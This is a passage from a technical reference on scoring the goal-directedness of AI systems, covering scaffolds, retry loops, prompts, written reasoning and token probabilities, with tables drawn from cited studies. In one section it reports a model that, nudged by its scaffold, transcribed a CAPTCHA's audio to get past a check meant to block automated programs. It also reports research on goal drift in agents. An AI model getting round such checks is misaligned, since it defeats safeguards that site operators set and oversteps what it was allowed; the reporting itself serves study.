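The example also assumes, for simplicity, that the tests are perfect. If they also pass a fifth of the wrong answers, the original model's success rate falls from 93.6% to 85.3%, and the absorbed score falls from 1.078 to 0.809. The score for one call stays at 0.274. If the tests pass everything, the scaffold always submits the first answer, so the absorbed score is also 0.274.

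Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, measured how much a small model can gain from several attempts and imperfect tests. Their scaffold generates several programs in parallel, runs a set of visible tests, and picks the passing program to which the model gave the highest average probability. Hidden tests then decide whether the chosen program is correct. They compared a model with 7 billion parameters and eight attempts against a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family with one attempt:

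| Coding benchmark | 7 billion parameters, eight attempts | 32 billion parameters, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% |

When the model had to write its own tests, the system could also fail by generating a correct program but choosing an incorrect one. On BigCodeBench, the main limit was tests that gave the same results for correct and incorrect programs.

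Asking a model to check its work again helps much less than giving it a test that contains information about the right answer. Li and colleagues reviewed 45 tasks that the model Kimi K3 failed in a scaffold called openJiuwen. In 35 of them, the model finished by reporting that it had verified all the requirements. The scaffold often prompted the model to re-check, but this didn't decide the outcome in any of the matched runs they read. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of building checks into a scaffold, across seven models. Initial instructions and reminders during the work brought only modest average gains, which varied by model.

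### A calculator

A tool can also raise the score by changing the list of possible choices. Suppose a model answers an arithmetic question by choosing one of four calculator calls, and it picks the right one 95% of the time. Only the right call returns the correct answer, and the scaffold submits whatever the calculator returns.

When the calculator is part of the environment, the model's decision is which call to make, and the score is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.25) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.75) = 1.133. When the calculator is part of the agent, the decision is the final answer. If there are 100 possible answers, a random one is right 1% of the time, so the score is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.01) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.99) = 4.177. With 1,000 possible answers it is 6.364, although the model and the calculator do the same thing in all three cases.

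To separate the calculator's contribution from the length of the answer list, one needs to know how the model does without the calculator. Suppose it works out the answer in its head and is right 30% of the time:

| Possible final answers | With the calculator absorbed | Without a calculator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.133 | 0.006 | 1.126 |
| 100 | 4.177 | 0.778 | 3.399 |
| 1,000 | 6.364 | 1.462 | 4.902 |

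Reading down a column shows the effect of the list of possible answers. With only four answers, absorbing the calculator would leave the score at 1.133, so the whole rise to 4.177 comes from having 100 answers. Reading across a row shows what the calculator adds when the list stays the same.

The calculator adds more nats when the list of answers is longer, so the two effects don't simply add up. Making a long list ten times longer raises the score by roughly the success rate times ln 10, which is about 2.2 nats with the calculator (95% success) and 0.7 without it (30%). The score's share of the ceiling changes less, rising from 91% to 92% with the calculator and from 17% to 21% without it when the list grows from 100 answers to 1,000. As the list grows further, this share approaches the success rate.

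The random caller, the counterpart of the random guesser, picks the right one of four calls 25% of the time. It scores 0 when the calculator counts as part of the environment. When the calculator counts as part of the agent and there are 100 possible answers, it scores 0.596, because the calculator's arithmetic turns a correct guess among four calls into the right answer out of 100.

### How much scaffolds change a fixed model's performance

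Several recent studies have kept a model fixed and changed its scaffold. They report success rates or similar performance measures, but not MEG scores. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (October 2026), Rodionov moved some of the control from the model into scripted code. The agent played 25 interactive puzzle games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which scores both the levels completed and the number of actions used. Rodionov tested two OpenAI models, each at two reasoning-effort settings, and ran the full set of games three times in nearly every case.

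The baseline scaffold prompted the model to continue until it had finished. A second version prompted it to stop and report when unsure, and a script then prompted it only to carry on. A third version also took over the decision to restart a game after a loss. The most specialised scaffold organised the records by level and attempt and required the model to keep a written account of how the game worked, but supplied no extra rules or solutions.

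| Model and reasoning effort | Baseline | Stop and report | Scripted restarts | Specialised scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.57 | 34.86 | 45.92 | 53.19 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.45 | 52.36 | 61.44 | 71.11 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, extra high | 70.81 | 77.33 | 84.59 | 92.24 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 89.59 | 90.96 | 93.31 | 97.85 |

The scripted restarts are a real example of moving a decision from the model to the scaffold. The model already had the rule for when to restart, but performance improved when a script applied it. An analyst who scored only the model's choices would have one fewer kind of decision to count. Treating the scaffold as part of the agent would credit the combined system with the improvement.

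The better results also cost more. For GPT-5.5 at high effort, the specialised scaffold used nearly seven times as many tokens as the baseline, weighted by price, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gains came from better control or more computation. On Terminal-Bench, a set of practical command-line tasks, the stop-and-report instruction changed the success rate by between −1.50 and +2.25 percentage points.

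*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compares three scaffolds with five models on 139 general-assistant questions, with three attempts at each. On the harder questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was right 56% of the time in a simple loop of reasoning and acting, and 84% when the scaffold divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. These figures exclude attempts affected by a software fault. If those attempts count as failures, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds is 14 points instead of 28. The simple loop also had a somewhat different set of tools, so not all of the gap comes from its structure.

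Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. The results were the opposite on the harder questions, where Opus had the largest gap after faulty attempts were removed. But GPT-5.5, another leading model, had a gap of only 6 points.

Changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of two models. Li and colleagues ran five models in four configurable scaffolds, and also ran two of the models in their makers' own scaffolds. On 63 difficult command-line tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 57% in the OpenHands scaffold and 30% in the PI scaffold, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI. Each result comes from one counted run per task, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

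*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports larger gaps in results collected from other studies. On a small set of software repair tasks, switching between two scaffolds changed the success rate by 34 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by nearly 48 for o4-mini.

Other studies find that the scaffold matters much less. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three scaffolds on 642 software repair tasks. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 percentage points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. Most of the rest was variation between runs on the same task. All nine combinations solved at least 84% of the tasks, which left little room for a scaffold to help.

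That can't be the whole explanation. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) chose tasks with success rates of only 38 to 50%, and still found that three scaffolds differed by no more than 8 points. With 50 tasks, most of these differences were indistinguishable from chance. Token use varied far more, with one scaffold using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another.

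Changing the scaffold also affects some models much more than others on the same tasks. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long office-style tasks in several languages, GLM-5.1's success rate varied by less than one percentage point across scaffolds, while Claude Opus 4.8's ranged from 69.8% to 92.3%.

It is unclear whether scaffolds matter less as models improve. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports a range of 33.6 to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on software repair and a narrower range of 73.2 to 77.6% for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) calls the question contested. It cites Starace's result alongside a ten-model comparison by Hu and others, in which more capable models gained less from a fuller scaffold on bug repair but more on open-ended programming.

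### Who makes the repair

Some of these gaps come from differences in what the scaffold reports to the model. In matched runs, Li and colleagues found that the model had started 180 of 192 responses to signs of failure. But a model can respond only to a failure that the scaffold reports. In one task, Kimi K3 wrote a command that left an image editor waiting for input forever. PI had no default time limit for commands, so the model received nothing and the run ended at the deadline. In openJiuwen, the same mistake produced a timeout message after 300 seconds, and the model then found the cause, checked the image and completed the task.

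The analyst's choice of boundary between agent and environment determines whether the silence counts against the model. If the scaffold is part of the environment, an unreported failure leaves the model no further choice to get wrong, though its failure to set a time limit still counts. If the scaffold is part of the agent, the combined system fails in one case and succeeds in the other.

The scaffold can also make a model persist when it would otherwise stop. In another task, GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs, and asked the user to complete it. Two scaffolds ended the run there. Another, openJiuwen, sent a generic automatic message telling the model to continue. After a second such message, the model transcribed the audio version of the test, passed it and finished the task. An absorbed score would correctly count the result as evidence that the whole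 system pursues the task, but it would be misleading as evidence about the model's own inclination to keep going.

### From success rates to MEG scores

No published study appears to have computed a MEG score for a language model agent. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* uses its own capability-adjusted measure. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite MEG in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* but use other measures. They had a language model navigate grids towards a goal square and recorded how often its moves were optimal, how random they were, and how far their distribution was from that of an optimal policy.

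Their setting would suit MEG well. The model sees the whole grid and each of its four moves has a predictable result, so soft value iteration could produce the predictions. The researchers also estimated the model's move probabilities from repeated runs.

The formal work closest to MEG for scaffolded models is *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, Shen and Shu, 2026). It counts every call to the model as a decision, including retries, and lets each decision depend on the scaffold's stored results and remaining budget. This resembles the three-call description of the retry loop. The paper proves that the model's reward, including a penalty for departing from a reference policy, equals the best such reward available in that scaffold minus a loss from the model's own choices. The loss is a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the optimal policy, whereas MEG measures improvement over random choice.

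Their experiments show why a success rate alone can't separate the two parts. One new scaffold let a trained web-browsing model make two clicks in a single decision. This slightly raised the best reward available, but the model's success rate fell because it had learned to work in the old scaffold. After further training in the new one, it did better than before. Another test reversed the order of the fields in the model's input without changing their contents. Success fell from 85.0% to 19.2%, although the optimal decisions were the same. MEG's predictions would also be the same for both orders, so a lower MEG score would come entirely from the change in the model's behaviour.

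If random choice almost never solves a task, the absorbed score is close to *p* ln(1/*q*), where *p* is the system's success rate and *q* is random choice's. Based on the published success rates, Claude Opus 5's absorbed score on the command-line tasks would then be nearly twice as high in OpenHands as in PI, whatever the exact value of *q*. The scores in nats would still depend on *q*, which these studies do not measure.

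Scoring the calls with the scaffold treated as part of the environment would take more work. Random text would rarely form a valid command, so someone would have to choose a list of possible actions and then run random choices from that list through each scaffold.

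## A language model's instructions and written reasoning

Even when a language model has no tools or retries, an analyst must decide whether the instructions someone else wrote for it are part of the system or outside it. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the analyst must make the same choice about that text.

### Instructions

Suppose a model receives the instruction "left" or "right", with equal probability, and always moves to that side. The move is the decision variable and the instruction is its input. With the final position as the target, the score is 0. If utility depends only on position, each move has the same utility under either instruction. The prediction doesn't depend on inputs that are irrelevant to the goal, so it is the same for both instructions. Since the model goes left half the time, the best such prediction gives each move a probability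 of 1/2.

If the analyst adds the instruction to the targets, the utility function can reward being on the side the instruction names. Obeying is then the only optimal policy, and the score is 0.693 nats. MacDermott and colleagues use goal-conditional agents, which receive their goal as an input, to explain why targets may include variables upstream of the decisions. An analyst can see the full goal-directedness of such an agent only by including the instruction among the targets.

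The analyst can also fix the prompt at "left" and count it as part of the system. The model then always ends up on the left, and the score is 0.693 with position as the only target. If the prompt is fixed at "right" instead, the model always ends up on the right and the score is the same.

The scores of 0 and 0.693 reflect a real difference between two systems. The model alone scores 0 because it goes wherever it is instructed to go and favours neither side. Adding a fixed prompt gives the system a goal that lasts until someone edits the prompt, so it scores 0.693.

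Other models fill out the comparison. The left-leaning model below always obeys "left" but obeys "right" only half the time.

| Model | Target: position | Targets: instruction and position | Prompt fixed at "left" | Prompt fixed at "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Obeys 90% of the time | 0 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Left-leaning | 0.131 | 0.347 | 0.693 | 0 |
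| Always goes left | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

When the targets include the instruction, the score is the average of the two fixed-prompt scores, because the utility function can reward different positions under different instructions. The obedient model and the one that always goes left therefore get the same score. Subtracting the score for position alone separates them. This leaves *H*(*D*) − *H*(*D* | *I*), the mutual information between the move *D* and the instruction *I*, which measures how much knowing the instruction reduces uncertainty about the move. It is 0.693 for the obedient model, 0.216 for the left-leaning one and 0 for the one that always goes left.

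One can also check steerability without MEG. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compares how strongly a model endorses rights-limiting actions when the prompt favours government power and when it favours individual rights. A larger gap means a more steerable model. Gemma 3 27B had a large gap in English, Romanian and Chinese, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted steering in some languages. For the models in the table, the gap is the difference in how often each goes left under the two instructions. It is 100 percentage points for the obedient model, 50 for the left-leaning one and 0 for the one that always goes left.

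The score for position alone also depends on what users ask for. If 90% of the instructions are "left", the obedient model's score rises from 0 to 0.368, even though the model hasn't changed. When the targets include the instruction, the score stays at 0.693.

As with the broken thermostat, any constant behaviour gets the maximum fixed-prompt score. This doesn't happen when the goal requires different moves in different situations. Suppose the prompt names a room, and the model starts to the left or right of it with equal probability. For the goal of being in that room, a model that always gets there scores 0.693 and one that always goes left scores 0.

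### How settled a prompted aim is

Some instructions are more fixed than others. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models trained to prioritize system messages, then developer messages, then user messages when instructions conflict. An analyst could reasonably count the system and developer messages as part of a deployed product and the user's message as an input.

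A prompt can change how hard a model tries as well as what it tries to do. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* found that motivating and demotivating system prompts changed performance, but did not raise it to the level the models' capabilities would allow. A score measured with a fixed prompt therefore applies to that prompt, and another wording of the same goal may give a different score.

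The aim may also weaken during a long task. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents kept the goal in their system prompt over long interactions, the longest of which exceeded 140,000 tokens. In one setting, the agents first worked on an instrumental goal, one that serves as a step towards another. The longer they worked on it, the further their stated goals moved from the original.

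*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) finds that most of the recent models it tested resist ordinary pressure of this kind and generally keep to their assigned goal, which was to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund. But when their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had drifted, they often adopted the drift instead of correcting it. So an analyst who counts the system prompt as part of the agent has to decide whether to count the inherited record too. If only the prompt is fixed, the aim varies with the record, whereas fixing both may give the system a steady aim that differs from the one in its prompt.

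### Reasoning before an answer

Suppose a model has to pick one of four answers to each question. It first writes out its reasoning, then copies the conclusion as its answer. On every question, the reasoning reaches the right conclusion 60% of the time, and otherwise it is equally likely to reach each of the three wrong ones. For now, we can treat the reasoning as a single variable with four values, one for each conclusion.

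If the analyst lists the question as an input to the answer, the score is 0.274 whether the reasoning is exposed, absorbed or promoted, the same as for one call in the retry example. The question already determines the right answer, so the reasoning is redundant, as the scout's squeak is when the runner can see the cheese.

Suppose the analyst exposes the reasoning but draws no arrow from the question to the answer. Given only the reasoning, its conclusion has a 60% chance of being right and each alternative has about 13%. Copying the conclusion is the only optimal policy, so the score is ln 4 = 1.386, the maximum. The score would be the same if the reasoning were right only 30% of the time, because it measures only the copying. Mistakes in the reasoning count as part of the environment, like the thermostat's exposed sensor.

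That graph is right for a scaffold in which one model reasons and a second model answers without seeing the question, but wrong for a single model that writes both the reasoning and the answer. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce text one token at a time. As Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Correlation or Causation*, each token can depend on any text before it. The answer can therefore depend on both the question and the reasoning.

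Fu and colleagues tested which of the two the answer actually depends on. In one test, they replaced the model's reasoning steps with random ones. In another, they kept the reasoning and added a hint to the question that favoured a wrong answer. GPT-4's accuracy was:

| Task | Normal | Random reasoning | Misleading hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 99.8% | 99.4% | 82.6% |
| Multiplication | 81.6% | 4.0% | 84.8% |
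| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.6% | 93.2% | 94.6% |

On addition problems, the answer depended on the question and hardly at all on the reasoning. On multiplication problems it was the other way round, since the small change after the hint was not statistically significant. The graph for multiplication should still keep the arrow from the question to the answer, because the inputs in MEG are the variables that a decision can respond to, whether or not it does. The graph would fit the model's normal behaviour with or without the arrow, but in the four-answer example the two graphs give 0.274 and 1.386.

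### Counting every token

Real reasoning has far more than four possible values. If it consists of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, promoting every token adds 100 × ln 50,000 = 1,082 nats to the ceiling, for a total of about 1,083. The score stays at 0.274, so its share of the ceiling falls from 20% to about 0.025%.

Current models can write much more than that. The smaller model in OpenAI's report, gpt-oss-20b, has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and averaged more than 20,000 reasoning tokens per problem on the AIME mathematics contest. Promoting 20,000 tokens would raise the ceiling to about 244,000 nats. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random answer is right 0.1% of the time. The model solved 91.7% of the 2025 problems without tools at its highest reasoning level. The short form for tasks that succeed or fail gives it a score of 6.05 nats, about 0.0025% of that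 ceiling.

Adding the text to the targets would cause the opposite problem. Suppose that whenever the four-answer model saw a given question, it wrote the same 100 tokens and gave the same answer. Some utility function over questions and texts rewards exactly what it writes, so the score would be the full 1,083 nats, even if every answer were wrong. MacDermott and colleagues' warning against scoring a language model on the text it outputs applies here.

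### Removing the reasoning

Relabelling the reasoning doesn't change the model's behaviour, but removing it creates a different system that may behave differently. If the four-answer model were right only 30% of the time without reasoning, its score would fall from 0.274 to 0.006 because its behaviour had changed. GPT-4's collapse in multiplication is an extreme real example, although random reasoning may mislead a model more than no reasoning would.

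Changing the amount of reasoning also changes behaviour. Developers set the reasoning level of the gpt-oss models with a keyword in the system prompt, and a higher level produces longer reasoning on average. OpenAI's accuracy figures for gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, without tools, imply these scores:

| Reasoning level | Accuracy | Score for the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 37.1% | 1.90 |
| Medium | 72.1% | 4.39 |
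| High | 91.7% | 6.05 |

The decision, its inputs and the random baseline are the same in every row, so the whole rise comes from the model's behaviour.

Reasoning doesn't always improve answers. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested models that answer questions about images, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. Reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 63.6% to 70.4% on visual mathematics problems, but lowered it from 79.3% to 76.2% on identifying breeds of cats and dogs. A similar fall in accuracy in the four-answer example would lower the MEG score.

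### A language model in a grid

The grid study by Arghal and colleagues raises both questions, because the model, gpt-oss-20b, gets its goal from the prompt and reasons before each move. It received each grid as a text map, with instructions to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The grids had five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities, from open floor to a maze without loops. Each combination of size and density had ten grids, for a total of 300, and the model did ten runs on each grid.

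The researchers used low reasoning effort because at higher settings the model failed to finish reasoning on large or dense grids, even with 10,000 tokens. They ended a run once it reached 1.5 times the length of the shortest path.

The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floor to 66.6% in the mazes. Reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model thus headed for the goal wherever the map put it, much as the obedient model follows "left" and "right". An analyst applying MEG would have to include the goal's location among the targets, because it changes from grid to grid.

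From the published figures, we can roughly score a single move against the goal of taking a shortest path. In a maze without loops, exactly one of the four moves is optimal, so random choice succeeds 25% of the time. At 66.6% accuracy, the model scores 0.382 nats per move, or 28% of the maximum. On open floor, the model's perfect moves score 1.386 nats where only one move is optimal and 0.693 where two are. These scores are not for reaching the goal over a whole run.

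Some of the model's behaviour did not come from its instructions. When it needed a key to open a door on the way to the goal, it succeeded in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short paths, one with a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that the prompt did not fully override this association. An analyst who treats the prompt as a complete statement of the model's goal would miss this tendency.

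### Why token probabilities mislead

Arghal and colleagues measured how random the model's moves were by counting how often it chose each move over repeated runs. They rejected the easier method of reading off the probability the model assigns to each move's token, because the model has usually settled on a move by the end of its reasoning, and the probability of that move's token is then close to 1.

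The four-answer model shows how large the resulting error could be. Once the model has written its reasoning, it gives a probability of almost 1 to the answer it is about to copy. Suppose an analyst runs each question once, treats this probability as the model's policy for that question, and scores each question separately. A question scores 1.386 if the answer is right, because the policy looks perfect. It scores ln(4/3) = 0.288 if the answer is wrong, because the policy seems to avoid the right answer every time and MEG also gives a positive score for reliable failure. The average is 0.947, more than three times the correct score of 0.274.

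The policy that MEG needs is the chance of each answer given the question, before any reasoning exists. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) defines this distribution as a sum over every piece of reasoning that leads to the same answer. With *q* for the question, *r* for the reasoning and *a* for the answer, it is

$$\pi(a\mid q)=\sum_{r}\pi(r\mid q)\,\pi(a\mid q,r)$$

The token probability after one run is π(*a* | *q*, *r*) for one piece of reasoning *r*. Nobody can list every possible piece of reasoning, but an analyst can run the model many times and either average the token probabilities or count the answers. In the example, both methods give 60% for the right answer.

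The uncertainty in the answer divides in the same way:

$$H(A\mid Q)=H(A\mid Q,R)+I(A;R\mid Q)$$

The left side is the model's uncertainty about its answer before reasoning, which is 1.112 nats in the example. The first term on the right is the uncertainty left after reasoning, which is 0, and the token probabilities measure only this term. The second term is the uncertainty that the reasoning removes. Because the second term is never negative, token probabilities on average make a model look at least as predictable as it is.

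Models differ in how much uncertainty remains in the answer token after reasoning. In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) asked models 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object appeared in a picture, then tested whether uncertainty in the answer token could separate wrong "yes" answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A Qwen model that answered directly scored 0.899, while its reasoning counterpart scored 0.492. But a GLM model that also reasoned scored 0.716, and Singal concludes that the collapse depends on how developers train a model.

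Welch and colleagues tested the cause more directly. They took reasoning in which the model had already mentioned its answer, masked every mention, and recalculated the probability of the same answer. They then scored how well this probability ranked right answers above wrong ones, with 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. Masking the mentions raised the score from 0.141 to 0.475, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Much of the extra confidence therefore came from the model having already written its answer, whether right or wrong.

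On the visual mathematics problems, reasoning raised the ranking quality of agreement between ten sampled answers from 0.345 to 0.684 but lowered that of the answer's token probability from 0.432 to 0.219. This supports estimating a policy by sampling, although ranking answers by confidence is a different task from calculating MEG.

Counting also introduces error when there are few runs, by inflating the score. A random guesser choosing among four answers should score 0. If it answers each question ten times and the analyst fits a separate utility function to each question's ten answers, chance unevenness raises its average score to 0.17. With one run per question, it would score the maximum of 1.386. In the grids, ten runs share a starting square but then spread out, so some squares may have only one or two recorded moves.

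Knowing the goal reduces this problem, because we can then compute the average in MacDermott and colleagues' formula directly from recorded runs, fitting a single rationality parameter β to all of them. In the four-answer example, one run on each of many questions is enough to give a score close to 0.274, without estimating the model's policy on any single question.

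## Telling effects of the measure from facts about the system

Absorbing a thermostat's sensor lowers the score from 0.693 to 0.368 nats, which reflects the sensor's errors. Promoting the temperature of a room that stays comfortable by itself raises the score from 0 to 0.693 nats, but the rise would be just as large if someone had unplugged the heater. In an unfamiliar case, it may be unclear whether a change in the score comes from the system or only from the analyst's description of it.

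A change in the score reflects a fact about the system if it corresponds to a difference that someone could state and check without MEG. For example, a technician with a second thermometer can confirm that a sensor is wrong one time in ten, and a tester can switch off a retry loop and count how many more answers are wrong. If nothing differs except the analyst's list of variables, the change comes from the measure. This criterion and the checks below are this reference's own proposal. MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG depends on the choice of variables but give no procedure for comparing two choices.

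### Five checks

- Did the ceiling change? Promoting a variable with *k* options adds ln *k* to the ceiling, and so does making a list of options *k* times longer, whatever the system does.
- Did the random baseline change? The same success rate earns a higher score when random choice succeeds less often.
- Did a target become a decision? If so, a steady outcome can earn a high score even if nothing is working to keep it steady.
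- Is an input missing that the system needs, or could at least respond to? A success rate that the causal graph can't reproduce is a sign of this.
- Does breaking or replacing a component change behaviour as the score suggests? If absorbing a component raises the score, the system should do worse without it. If absorbing it lowers the score, a faultless replacement should make the system do better.

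An analyst can check the ceiling, the baseline, the targets and the inputs on paper, but checking what happens when a component breaks or is replaced requires an experiment or reliable figures for how often the component fails.

If the checks done on paper find nothing and the experiment agrees with the score, the change in score reflects the system. If the checks find something and behaviour stays the same, the change comes from the measure. If the checks find something and behaviour also changes, both are usually involved. The exception is a missing input, which means that one of the two scores comes from a wrong graph. The analyst should discard that score whatever the experiment shows.

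The table applies the checks to the main shifts calculated so far.

| Shift | Score | Found on paper | Effect of breaking or replacing a component | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat's sensor: exposed, then absorbed | 0.693 → 0.368 | Nothing | A perfect sensor raises correct actions from 90% to 100% | System |
| Leaky room: outside, then promoted | 0.368 → 0.120 | Higher ceiling; target became a decision | Sealing the leak raises comfort from 74% to 90% | Both |
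| Room in a mild climate: outside, then promoted | 0 → 0.693 | Higher ceiling; lower baseline; target became a decision | Switching the heater at random leaves comfort at 100% | Measure |
| Perfect memory: left out, then absorbed | 0 → 0.693 | Needed input missing at first | Scrambling the memory cuts success from 100% to 50% | Measure |
| Memory with 10% writing errors: exposed, then absorbed | 0.693 → 0.368 | Nothing | Faultless writing raises success from 90% to 100% | System |
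| Perfect memory: absorbed, then promoted | 0.693 → 1.386 | Higher ceiling | Scrambling the memory cuts success from 100% to 50% | Both |
| Retry loop: one call scored alone, then loop absorbed | 0.274 → 1.078 | Nothing | Removing the loop cuts success from 93.6% to 60% | System |
| Retry loop: three calls with the loop outside, then loop absorbed | 0.330 → 1.078 | Lower ceiling; lower baseline | Removing the loop cuts success from 93.6% to 60% | Both |
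| Calculator: outside, then absorbed with 100 possible answers | 1.133 → 4.177 | Higher ceiling; lower baseline | Removing the calculator cuts success from 95% to 30% | Both |
| Absorbed calculator: 100 possible answers, then 1,000 | 4.177 → 6.364 | Higher ceiling; lower baseline | None, since no component moves | Measure |
| Instruction: an input, then fixed at "left" | 0 → 0.693 | Nothing | Changing it to "right" sends the model to the other side | System |
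| Written reasoning: question hidden from the answer, then listed | 1.386 → 0.274 | Available input missing at first | Faultless reasoning raises accuracy from 60% to 100% | Measure |

One can separate the two influences in a mixed case by changing either the component or the description while holding the other fixed.

Comparing the leaky room with a room that has no leak shows which changes come from the leak. Without a leak, promoting the next temperature leaves the score at 0.368, so the leak accounts for the leaky room's whole fall to 0.120. The score as a share of the ceiling drops from 53% to 27% even without a leak, because the ceiling doubles. The leak lowers it further, to 9%.

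The extra 0.693 nats for the promoted memory reflect a real dependence on it, since they disappear if the cue stays visible. But the size of the increase depends on which steps the analyst counts as decisions. The memory that copies its bit at ten successive steps scores 7.625 if every copy counts, but 1.386 if the analyst counts only the first copy and the final move and averages over the rest.

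The retry loop's score rises from 0.330 to 1.078 because the baseline changes. However, the difference between the two baselines is itself a fact about the loop, which raises a random guesser's success rate from 25% to 57.8%. The score of 0.330 is relevant to what the model does with its three tries, while 1.078 is relevant to how well the whole product finds answers.

Removing the calculator while keeping the list at 100 answers lowers the score from 4.177 to 0.778. This drop is the better measure of the calculator's real contribution.

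### Dividing by the ceiling

Reporting the score as a share of the ceiling can correct for changes in the ceiling. This works well for the calculator, whose share barely changes when the list of answers grows from 100 to 1,000. The perfect recall policy also gets 100% whether the analyst absorbs its memory or promotes it.

However, the share falls whenever the analyst promotes something that the goal doesn't require. If the ceiling was *L*, promoting an irrelevant variable with *k* options doesn't change the score but multiplies the share by *L*/(*L* + ln *k*). That is why the perfect mouse's share fell when it had spare memory, and why the four-answer model's share fell when every token of its reasoning counted as a decision. Anyone who wanted a system to look less goal-directed could promote irrelevant variables until its share was as low as they liked, without changing the system.

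Another option is to divide the score by the score a perfect policy would get. For tasks that meet the conditions of the short form, the perfect score is ln(1/*q*), where *q* is the success rate of random choice. Unneeded memory and reasoning don't affect *q*, so the mouse returns to 100% and the four-answer model to 20%. But the percentage still depends on the baseline. In the retry example, it is 20% for one call, 60% for three calls with the loop outside, and 78% with the loop absorbed. Calculating it also requires working out what a perfect policy would achieve, which is easy in these examples but hard in most real tasks.

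### A heater that cools

The fifth check requires an experiment, and a simple one is possible with the thermostat. Suppose an electrician rewires the heater so that switching it on cools the room and switching it off lets the room warm up. The thermostat still follows its old rule and turns the device on in a cold room 90% of the time. This is now the wrong action, so the room becomes comfortable only 10% of the time.

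With the sensor absorbed, the score is

$$0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}+0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}=-0.161+0.529=0.368$$

which is exactly what it was before the rewiring. The best-fitting rationality parameter β has gone from 2.197 to −2.197, so the prediction now favours the action that makes the room uncomfortable.

MacDermott and colleagues accept this consequence of their definition. They regard MEG as measuring how unlikely it is that a system's performance on a utility function is an accident, and thorough failure is as hard to achieve by accident as thorough success. But they also offer an optional adjustment for anyone who thinks that such a system should have a negative score, which is to multiply the score by the sign of

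$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}[U]$$

The rewired thermostat's average utility is 0.1, while random choice averages 0.5. The difference, 0.1 − 0.5, is negative, so the thermostat's score becomes −0.368.

The sign matters even more for a device that can detect the change and correct its rule. Suppose the device follows the old rule for some days after the rewiring and then reverses it. The table shows the average score per decision over the first 30 days.

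| When the device corrects its rule | Comfort over 30 days | Score | Score with the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 90% | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| After 3 days | 82% | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| After 15 days | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| After 27 days | 18% | 0.222 | −0.222 |
| Never | 10% | 0.368 | −0.368 |

Without the sign, a device that never corrects its rule gets the same score as one that corrects it at once, and a device that takes half the month to correct it scores lowest. Faster correction always gives a higher score when the sign is included.

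A drawback of the adjustment is that multiplying the utilities by a negative number changes the signed score but not the original score. The sign also makes no difference when the analyst supplies target variables instead of a utility function, because the search then covers both comfort and discomfort as goals. The rewired thermostat scores 0.368 for discomfort.

### Whether the policy adapts

The rewired thermostat reliably causes discomfort, but few people would conclude that it now wants discomfort. Its rule is the same, and only the effect of its actions has changed. Kenton and colleagues use this kind of change to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. They contrast an agent with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe but would not change if the pipe were wider.

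In the precise version of the test, each variable in the causal graph has a mechanism variable, which represents the rule by which that variable depends on its parents. For the thermostat, one mechanism is the rule for switching the heater, and another is the way comfort depends on the heater and the room. The experimenter changes the mechanism for comfort, holds every other mechanism except the switching rule fixed, and observes whether the switching rule changes.

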